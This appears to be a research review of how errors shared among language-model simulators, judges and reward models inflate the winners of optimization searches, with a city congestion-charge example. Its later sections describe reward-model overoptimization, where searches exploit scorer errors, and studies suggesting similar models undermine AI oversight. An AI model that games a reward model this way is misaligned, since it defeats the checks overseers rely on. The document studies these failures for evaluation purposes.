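For the winner of a search over random drafts, the gap averages (1 − r) times the overstatement. After a search of 1,000 drafts, the overstatement is 9.2 points, so the average gap is 9.2 points at r = 0 and 1.8 at r = 0.8. If the city stops whenever the gap exceeds six points, it stops about 74 percent of the time at r = 0 and 5 percent at r = 0.8. After a million drafts, the overstatement is 13.8 points, and those rates rise to 94 and 9 percent.

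Lowering the alarm's threshold would help somewhat, but it would also stop many searches over harmless differences, because the gap varies by chance too. At r = 0.8, the average gap after 1,000 drafts is only three quarters as large as this chance variation, compared with nearly twice as large at r = 0.

Disagreement among models can miss much of the error in simulated survey responses. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. Fifty-eight percent of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. Disagreement was better at flagging bad estimates of the difference between two countries than bad estimates for one country. When one estimate was off by more than ten points and another wasn't, the models disagreed more about the bad one 87 percent of the time for differences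 and 71 percent of the time for single countries.

The likely reason is that about two thirds of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancels when one country's figure is subtracted from another's. An error that is equal for all versions of the charge cancels in the same way. But Zerhoudi compared countries rather than policies, and some of the shared error in his data did vary between countries. Setting aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement only reduced the share that were wrong by more than ten points from 63.7 to 54.8 percent. Both percentages exclude the many comparisons that the data could not settle. He did not test what happens when someone searches for the highest simulated answer.

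Models can also be wrong when they all agree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave wrong answers to six of 198 difficult science questions. The researchers inspected the six and judged four to be genuine shared errors, each caused by a convention or shortcut that all the models had learned. Such errors were rare, but a search for high scores could select for them.

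### What averaging removes

If two models aren't enough, the city could average the scores of ten. Afrin and Shihab, whose preprint appeared in August 2026, study what happens when an optimizer searches for the highest average score from several models. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

As J grows, the variance approaches ρσ² rather than zero, because the models' separate errors cancel but the error they all share does not. J models reduce the variance only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. At ρ = 0.8, ten models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above 1.25.

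Afrin and Shihab's limit on the overstatement, √(2v log K) for K candidates, applies to a score averaged across simulators if v describes the error of the average. If a search compares 1,000 drafts using one simulator whose errors have a standard deviation of four points, the limit is 14.9 points. Averaging ten simulators with independent errors lowers the limit to 4.7 points, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is still 13.5 points.

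The square root of log K comes from limiting the largest error among the K candidates. Let z be the error of a candidate's average score. Saying that extreme errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution means that, for any positive λ, the average of exp(λz) for a single candidate is at most exp(λ²v/2). The largest of the K values of exp(λz) can't exceed their sum, so its average is at most K · exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ to minimize this limit gives √(2v log K). The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so its average has the same limit.

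In this limit, the effects of search strength and shared error multiply. Going from 1,000 drafts to a million raises the limit by 41 percent however much error the models share, which adds about 6 points to a limit of 13.5 but only about 2 to a limit of 4.7. The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and the proposal table shows that actual overstatement can stay almost level as shared error rises. The preprint also gives an upper limit of 2√(2v log K) on how much worse, on average, the winner can be than the best candidate searched.

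The same geometry explains why disagreement among models is a poor measure of their accuracy. The errors of J models form a point in J-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each model. Averaging keeps only the part of the error along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, while disagreement measures only the part at right angles to it. Models can therefore disagree sharply when their average is accurate, or agree closely when it is far off.

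### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Perhaps some cleverer statistic could find the shared error in the scores themselves. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can without further assumptions or outside information. Take any function h that assigns a number to each policy and averages zero over the candidates. Now imagine a second world in which the true value of each policy is V + h instead of V, and every model's error is smaller by h. Each score is true value plus error, so the two changes cancel:

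(V + h) + (e − h) = V + e.

Each model's score for a given policy is the same in both worlds. Any quantity calculated from the scores, such as an average, a correlation or a measure of disagreement, is therefore the same. But the true values differ, and the best policy may differ too.

For example, suppose the simulator and the adviser both give Version A 58 percent and Version B 54 percent. If these scores are right, the city should choose A. But if residents give A 50 percent and B 62 percent, both models overrate A by eight points and underrate B by eight, and the city should choose B. Rerunning the models or adding ten more that share the error would produce agreement in either case.

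*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents that select items for a human expert to judge. It assumes that all the agents use the same representation of an item, as if every model described a toll by its price, exemptions and rebate but left out who drives before dawn. The models' answers would depend only on that description, so they would be the same whether early-shift drivers liked or hated the toll. If the description fully determines the agents' answers, their accuracy could be anything from zero to 100 percent with identical outputs, and adding agents doesn't help.

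Neither proof rules out methods that assume something about the form of the errors, for instance that models from different companies are never wrong in the same way. The scores can't confirm that assumption, so the city would need another reason to believe it.

### Anchors that are wrong in the same way

The proof does not apply with an external anchor, because the anchor changes when true value changes. If the city surveys real residents about a policy, their answers will differ between the two imagined worlds. But surveys have their own errors, which can look like errors that the models share.

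Suppose an anchor reports V + a, where a is its error. When the city subtracts the anchor from a model's score, it gets e − a, where e is the model's error. If the two errors are independent, the variance of this difference is the variance of e plus the variance of a. The same a enters every comparison, so in these comparisons it can't be distinguished from an error that all the models share. If the anchor is a survey of 600 people, its sampling error is about two points. If the simulator's error has a standard deviation of four points, the city would then estimate a variance of 16 + 4 = 20 instead of 16.

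Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to add a second anchor with its own error, b. The city calculates e − a using one anchor and e − b using the other, and takes the covariance of the two differences. Because a, b and e are independent, this covariance equals the variance of e. In the preprint's simulation, the true variance of e was 0.625. With an anchor error of variance 1, one anchor gave an estimate of 1.626, and two anchors gave 0.623.

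This calculation fails if the anchors share the models' mistakes. Suppose the city uses two more language models as anchors, and they share 80 percent of their error variance with the simulator and with each other. The covariance of the differences is then 1 − r, or 0.2, instead of 1, because subtraction cancels the shared error that the method was meant to detect. The city would conclude that its simulator is very reliable, and the shrinkage formula would lower the winning score from 63.3 percent to 61.5 percent instead of 54.2 percent. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate model.

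Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far the anchors share the models' errors. With at least two models and two anchors, his formulas can recover this from the correlations among their scores if a single common factor explains all the shared error. The formulas count any mistake that affects every model and anchor equally as true quality. He also built a test of whether the single-factor assumption is plausible. Both real panels he tried, one of human raters and one of models from six providers, failed it. The estimator works in simulation but has not yet had a valid application to real data.

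### A small audit with real models

Afrin and Shihab also measured shared error among real reward models. Two small language models wrote up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts, and panels of one, two or four reward models picked the best. The four-model panel consisted of two versions of DeBERTa, a model based on Google's Gemma, and a model from Mistral. Together they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, which corresponds to an average error correlation slightly above one half.

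Using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's quality by 33 percent for one writing model and 46 percent for the other. The loss relative to the best available answer fell by only 10 and 16 percent, respectively. These results fit the theory that averaging improves the forecast more than the choice, but the panels also differed in which judges they included.

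The audit can't show whether judges from different families share fewer errors than judges from the same family, because both of its two-member panels used only DeBERTa models. Mixing families may not help much, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families.

Another limitation is that the audit had no direct measure of quality. It compared the judges with a separate model from the Llama family, so part of the apparent shared error may have been that model's own. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such reference models, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. A proposal for a congestion charge is much more like an open-ended prompt, where the two rankings tended slightly to run in opposite directions.

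The preprint also uses the two-anchor idea to derive a guarantee for the option a search selects. On the only suitable real task, which had 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. A useful guarantee would have required about 100,000 pairs.

### Anchoring the search to real people

The obvious check on a policy that has to win real people's approval is data from real people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes experiments on simulated responses as correct "only by assumption", whereas experiments on people are correct "by design". Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, similarly argue that matching human results in one study can't rule out systematic error in the next. They prefer to combine a small human sample with a large simulated one, using the human data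 to correct the simulated data. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using model outputs, also recommends a validation sample to remove bias from those outputs.

The simplest form of the correction subtracts the average difference between simulated and real answers in the human sample from the average simulated score. It needs no assumption about what the models have in common, but the human sample has to represent the cases being corrected. For example, Zerhoudi estimated the simulators' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their answers for five others, which reduced the mean error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections based on unrelated questions increased the error to 24.6 points.

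The correction worked best on questions where the error was similar everywhere. That is less useful for choosing between versions of a toll, because the city needs to know how the error varies with price and exemptions. A long search may also end at a combination unlike any the city surveyed. Still, the correction did not change how much Zerhoudi's simulators disagreed, so people had supplied information that the disagreement did not contain.

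People can also help find good policies that the models rejected. In Chang and Zhang's example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who accept 120. If we know only those decisions, the reviewers could have found anywhere from 13 to 100 percent of the papers worth accepting. If experts also judged a random 192 of the other 800, we could estimate how many good papers the reviewers missed, to within 5 percent of the whole collection. Adding more AI reviewers wouldn't increase the number of papers experts need to judge. For a city, though, every judgment would require a survey, and 192 surveys about rejected tolls would be expensive.

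A cheaper plan is to survey residents about the 20 highest-scoring versions. If the city asks 1,000 people about each version, each result has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Choosing the version with the best result brings back the optimizer's curse on a smaller scale. Even if all 20 versions were equally popular, the winner's result would be only about three points too high on average, and a new survey of the winner would remove that excess. The survey would still measure opinion before the charge begins, and it could not find a better version that both models had already discarded.

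## Measurements of the errors that models share

The value of a second opinion from the adviser depends on r, the fraction of error variance that the adviser shares with the simulator. Researchers have mostly measured shared error on exam questions, job applications and short texts, where they can compare a model's output with a right answer or a human rating. Only some of their measures estimate a quantity similar to r.

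### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest comparison is in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which used records from two public leaderboards. One held the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The other held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both had missed and counted how often both picked the same wrong answer. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 12.7 percent agreement on the first leaderboard and 33.3 percent on the second. The actual agreement averaged 42.3 percent on the first and 60 percent on the second.

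Models that shared a company or base architecture agreed only a little more often. On the first leaderboard, models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points. On the second, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there, with two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing 13.6 points more often than two average ones.

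Different company names also don't guarantee that models err independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 picked the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Agreement on wrong answers differs from r because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong or how large their errors are, and a forecast of approval can be off by one point or by twenty. A third dataset in the study gives a measure closer to r. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 when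 both were one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added 0.02, which could be due to chance.

The figure of 0.65 probably overstates r, because both differences include the human rater's error. If the variance of that error were a quarter of the variance of a model's error, r would be 0.56, and if the variances were equal, r would be 0.30. The researchers acknowledge that such ratings are subjective, so the adjustment could be large.

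### Similarity beyond what accuracy explains

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

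Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew at random from the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that put the same probability on the right answers as these two do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For example, if two models each assign a probability of 0.5 to the right answer on ten-option questions, unrelated models would agree 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5)/9, or 27.8 percent of the time. If the two models' observed agreement is 50 percent, CAPA is 0.31. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

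Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

They also tested whether models give higher grades to models similar to themselves. Nine models graded free-text answers by 39 models without seeing an answer key. Grades rose with similarity to the grader (an average correlation of 0.84), and correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy. One grader, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, marked 71 percent of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct and 67 percent of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice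 version of the test (51 percent against 41).

An adviser that reviews the policy the simulator ranks highest has no correct answers to check against either. But CAPA measures agreement between choices rather than the size of errors in a forecast, so it is not the same as r. The evidence is also correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and that nobody has a good method for this.

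### How much independence nine models have

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports correlations for a simpler kind of error. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the averaging formula, nine models with that average correlation are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

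All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

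People share errors on this task too. Simulated panels of ten people, made by drawing from the 100 human labels, were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of sentences, about twice as many as the models were worth.

Scoring answers only as right or wrong discards the size of each error, which lowers the correlation. If a model gets an item wrong whenever its underlying error passes a threshold, a correlation of 0.39 at these error rates corresponds to about 0.6 between the underlying errors, which is near the unadjusted figure for résumés.

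Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a September preprint, gives little reason to expect stronger models to catch the errors that weaker ones miss. It compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers and write no text. On graded scales, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with human ratings. Passing uncertain cases to a vendor's more capable model improved results by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, because that model repeated the same errors. Inconsistent human ratings could explain some of the agreement, since they would make even two good judges match each other better than they match the ratings.

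The following estimates are the most comparable with r. Spiro's and Zerhoudi's come from the forecasting and survey studies described earlier.

| Source | Task | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Relation between two sentences | Correlation of right-or-wrong records | 0.39 |
| Zerhoudi | Simulated survey answers | Share of error variance common to six models | 0.58 |
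| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* | Fit between résumé and job | Correlation of rating errors | 0.65 |
| Spiro | Forecasts of events | Correlation of forecasting errors | 0.77 |

Zerhoudi's task most closely resembles simulating residents. If the adviser writes the proposals in the two-model calculation, values of r from 0.39 to 0.77 reduce the winner's true approval from 56.0 percent to between 54.5 and 52.9 percent. This assumes that the two models' errors are as strongly correlated across versions of one policy as across a whole set of questions, which may be false.

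### Good correlation and bad choices

A search compares answers to a single question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that a judge's scores can look accurate across many questions even when the judge is bad at comparing answers to the same question. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

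The main reason is that some prompts get better answers than others from every model. These differences between prompts made up 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores. They raise the overall correlation but don't help anyone choose between four answers to one prompt. GPT-5 also gave only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs of answers were tied.

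A simulator could have the same weakness. If it correctly predicts that residents like free school lunches and dislike tolls, it will look accurate across a hundred policies even if it can't tell a good toll from a bad one. Adding deliberately bad options to the test makes the problem worse. When Landesberg added an unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, but GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the serious answers.

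Other judges showed the same gap on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The values in the last two columns are close, as the rule from *Proof-Carrying Cognition* predicts for normal distributions. GPT-5.2 looks much better than the others, but Landesberg calls the reference scores proxies for quality. Any biases that a judge shared with the source of those scores would count as accuracy here.

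Recalibrating the judges' scores raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but did not improve the choices. When there were only two answers to choose from, showing them to GPT-5 side by side raised the share of the possible gain that its choices captured from 21 to 61 percent. With four answers and a fixed budget, side-by-side comparison did worse than scoring. In a small pilot, one model wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts, which more closely resembles an adviser's redrafting. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices captured only 2 percent of the possible gain.

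Landesberg tested each judge separately, so none of these figures measures shared error. But r can differ in the same way between a mixed set of policies and versions of one policy. For example, half of each model's error variance might concern the kind of policy (tolls in general) and half the particular version. If the models share only the first half, their errors have a correlation of 0.5 across all policies but zero among versions of the toll, so the adviser is an independent check on the search. If they share only the second half, the overall correlation is again 0.5, but the correlation among versions of the toll is 1, so the adviser provides no check.

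Zerhoudi's data are slightly closer to the first case, because most of the shared error did not vary between countries. A city would need to measure how much of the shared error varies between versions of a policy.

### Residents who change with the toll

Some errors arise because the policy changes who the model simulates. In a real experiment, researchers assign versions of a policy at random, so the same kinds of people face each one. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for simulated people. A prompt describes only a few traits, such as age and sex, and the model infers the others from the rest of the prompt, including the policy. In the paper's example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may continue the conversation as a serious athlete would.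 If the other coach gets a better rating, its advice may be better, or its simulated client may just be easier to please.

Write L for the traits in the prompt, x for the remaining traits, and a for the version of the policy. A real experiment measures the average response

Σₓ E[response | a, x, L] · P(x | L),

while the simulation produces

Σₓ E[response | a, x, L] · P(x | a, L).

Even if the first factor is exactly right, the comparison can still be wrong, because the mix of people in the second factor now depends on the policy.

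Here is how that could affect the toll, with invented numbers. Half of the city's drivers are well off. At $15, 60 percent of the well-off drivers and 20 percent of the others approve, or 40 percent overall. At $9, 60 percent of the well-off drivers and 40 percent of the others approve, or 50 percent overall. The simulator has each group's approval rates right, but a $15 toll suggests a richer city, so 80 percent of its simulated drivers at that price are well off. This raises simulated approval of the $15 toll to 52 percent. At $9, the simulator has the right mix of drivers and correctly puts approval at 50 percent. The $15 toll therefore leads by two points in the simulation, although it actually trails by ten.

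Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking simulated people about something the treatment can't change, such as their race. They compare the answers under the two treatments using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. If simulated drivers in the example reported their income, the distance would be ½(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3. In a real experiment with enough people, the distance would be close to zero. The test can miss drift if the question has little to do with the traits that are changing. Chance variation alone also produces a distance slightly above zero.

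They found evidence of drift in several major families of open and proprietary models. Their remedy is to ask simulated people about further traits after each treatment, pick one of the answers at random, and write it into the description used for both treatments. Adding traits relevant to the treatment and the outcome reduced the bias, while adding less relevant ones helped inconsistently and sometimes made it worse.

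Gui and Toubia are more skeptical of adding detail. In their grocery experiment, raising the price also changed the expiration date the model assumed. Giving each simulated shopper a demographic profile improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. Adding a rival product's price creates a different problem, because the model then gives weight to something many real shoppers never check. Similarly, a simulated driver whose description mentions income may think about money more than a real driver would. Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that the price is random. A city planning a congestion charge could try both methods and see whether its ranking of versions changes.

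Drift does not cancel when the city subtracts one version's score from another's, because the version itself causes the drift. A search can also exploit drift by finding wording that leads the model to simulate contented residents. It is less clear whether the adviser would make the same mistake. Two models trained on similar text could well associate high tolls with rich cities, but Lin and colleagues' test compares treatments within one model, so it can't show whether two models drift in the same direction.

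### Simulated effects against real ones

Simulated experiments have a mixed record of matching real ones, which suggests that drift is not severe everywhere. Gui and Toubia cite 2024 work by Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict treatment effects in 70 nationally representative American studies. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, but the predictions were systematically too large. They also cite 2025 work by Toubia and colleagues on 11 experiments in behavioral economics. The simulations predicted individuals' answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

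The 0.85 is encouraging, but it pools many different treatments, much as Landesberg's overall figure pools prompts. A model could reach it by separating strong treatments from weak ones, even if it couldn't rank ten similar messages. The exaggeration might matter less for choosing among messages, since doubling every effect wouldn't change their ranking.

The 2025 result suggests that a city's simulator could pass a reasonable first check, matching residents' existing survey answers one by one, and still be wrong about how those answers change with the toll.

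### Shared error at the top of the ranking

None of these studies measured how much error two models share about the highest-scoring policies. A hiring simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at the top of the models' rankings. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers using different models, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. This shows that the models agreed, but not that they shared errors, because some applicants may have suited none of the jobs.

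In a related simulation with human ratings of the applicants, employers did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. They did worst when they all used the same model. Replacing an accurate adviser with a weaker one just because its errors are different could therefore lead to worse decisions.

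The small audit by Afrin and Shihab came closer because it measured how much the answers that models had selected were overstated. However, it used another model as the standard and did not involve policies.

Among the top policies, shared error is better measured by a ratio than by a correlation, because selecting on the simulator's score changes the correlation and makes it hard to interpret. The ratio is the adviser's average overstatement of those policies divided by the simulator's, with both measured against surveys of real people. If errors are normally distributed, this ratio equals r. At r = 0.65, for example, the adviser would overstate the winner by 6.0 points when the simulator overstates it by 9.2. A rare flaw that leads both models to overstate a policy would push the ratio toward 1 in a long search, but would barely change the correlation in a test on ordinary drafts.

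## Experiments in which a language model optimizes another model's score

Chatbot developers optimize against a model's score whenever they tune a new chatbot, so they have studied winners with overstated scores for years. They begin with a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like a given answer to a prompt. It is trained on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model corresponds to the simulator, and the model that writes the answers corresponds to an adviser drafting proposals.

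Developers then search in one of two main ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the writer produces n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest, much as the city's adviser scored 1,000 drafts and kept the top scorer. In *reinforcement learning*, the writer produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the writer's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of these steps, the writer may produce answers that the original model would almost never have produced.

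### A large model in place of people

Paying people to judge answers at every stage of a search is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose score is treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues labeled 90,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to score the results.

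One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored below the average for the model that wrote the answers. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring the pothole answer slightly above the sponge (0.55 against 0.48).

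Gao and colleagues measure search strength by KL divergence, the distance between the original writer and the optimized one. For best-of-n selection, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This follows from ranking every answer the writer might give by score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. A single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale, but the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

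Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score R from the original writer's average. The gold scores fitted two formulas:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The researchers chose the first formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

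Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The table compares a better reward model with a worse one, using invented numbers and α = 1 for both.

| Answers compared | d | Gold score if β = 0.2 | Gold score if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.16 |
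| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | −0.26 |

The gold score peaks at about 1,400 answers with the better reward model and about 43 with the worse one, so a search of 1,000 answers is close to ideal with the better model but far too long with the worse one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the peak is a gold score of 1.5 at a distance of 7.4.

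Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Increasing the writer's size made less difference, though the study tried only two sizes. The writer with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same distance and ended with similar overstatement.

In these curves, the gold score eventually fell as the search grew stronger, so the reward models' errors cannot have been independent and normally distributed. With errors of that kind, a stronger search always raises true value on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

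*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that tune a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's preferences as its standard of quality.

The gold model isn't independent of the reward models it checks. All of them use the GPT-3 architecture, and the gold model labeled the training data for the small ones. If the models share errors about what people like, people would start to like the answers less before the gold score began to fall.

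### Five reward models from one base

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a search does less harm when it has to satisfy several reward models at once. The researchers repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and trained five reward models from the same pretrained model on the same data. The reward models differed only in the random starting values of their scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

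They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In searches of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of a single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score still peaked and then declined under the plain average, but not under the other two methods.

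Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods prevented the decline only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate the problem for best-of-n selection. However, the gold model produced the labels in their study too, so the experiment counts only failures to match the gold model as errors. Five models with different random seeds can fail to match it in different ways. But if the gold model itself misjudges people, all five may learn the same misjudgment, and the experiment would count it as correct.

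More recent evidence for combining reward models cautiously is weaker. Afrin and Shihab took five reward models, formed all 31 possible panels from them, and had each panel choose among up to 32 answers to school math problems. Each answer was either right or wrong, so they needed no gold model. The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, but neither using the lowest score nor penalizing disagreement clearly beat taking the plain average. With 32 answers to choose from, choosing by the average score of all five models gave a correct answer for only 10 percent of the test problems, although about 37 percent had a correct answer among the candidates.

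### Separate pretraining and stronger search

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) directly varied which pretrained model their reward models came from. They trained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies had the same design and learned from the same collection of web text, but each had a different random seed and a different sample of the text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks, two of which used human preferences. This produced 25 reward models per task and size.

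On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models agreed with the human choice 71.4 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one model picked the best of several summaries and the others scored its choice. For the largest models, the table shows how much higher the chosen summary scored than a random one, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix.

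| Summaries compared | Gain according to the model that chose | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying both search strength and the lineage of the models giving a second opinion. At every search strength, reviewers with the same pretraining confirmed about 89 percent of the claimed gain, and those with different pretraining confirmed about 76 percent. Because these shares stayed the same while the claimed gain grew, the gap in confirmed gain between the two groups widened from 0.09 with two summaries to 0.28 with 64. The two-model calculation predicts this pattern when errors are normally distributed.

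In that calculation, a reviewer confirms (1 + r)/2 of the simulator's claimed gain, where r is the fraction of error variance the two share. The figures of 89 and 76 percent would then correspond to an r of about 0.78 and 0.52, provided that true quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores. If quality contributed three times as much variance as error, r would be about 0.55 and 0.04. The experiment shows that separate pretraining makes a reviewer more independent, but not how much error the reviewer and simulator still share, because nobody knows the true quality of the summaries.

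Eisenstein and colleagues also used groups of five reward models to select answers, and judged the results with a larger T5 model they had trained on the same preferences. In one test, each group chose the summary with the highest average score out of 64. The summary chosen by five models with different pretraining beat an unoptimized summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single model.

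The differences were larger under reinforcement learning with small reward models. A lower KL penalty lets the writer move further from its starting model while optimizing the score. The next table gives the larger T5 model's score for the resulting summaries. Both groups again used average scores.

| KL penalty | One reward model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
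| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

Under the two highest penalties, the choice of reward models hardly mattered. Under the lowest, summaries from all three setups did much worse than at a penalty of 0.1, but the drop with separately pretrained models was only about a third of the drop with a single model (0.45 against 1.39). A city that compared one simulator with a panel in a short search could therefore conclude that the panel wasn't worth paying for.

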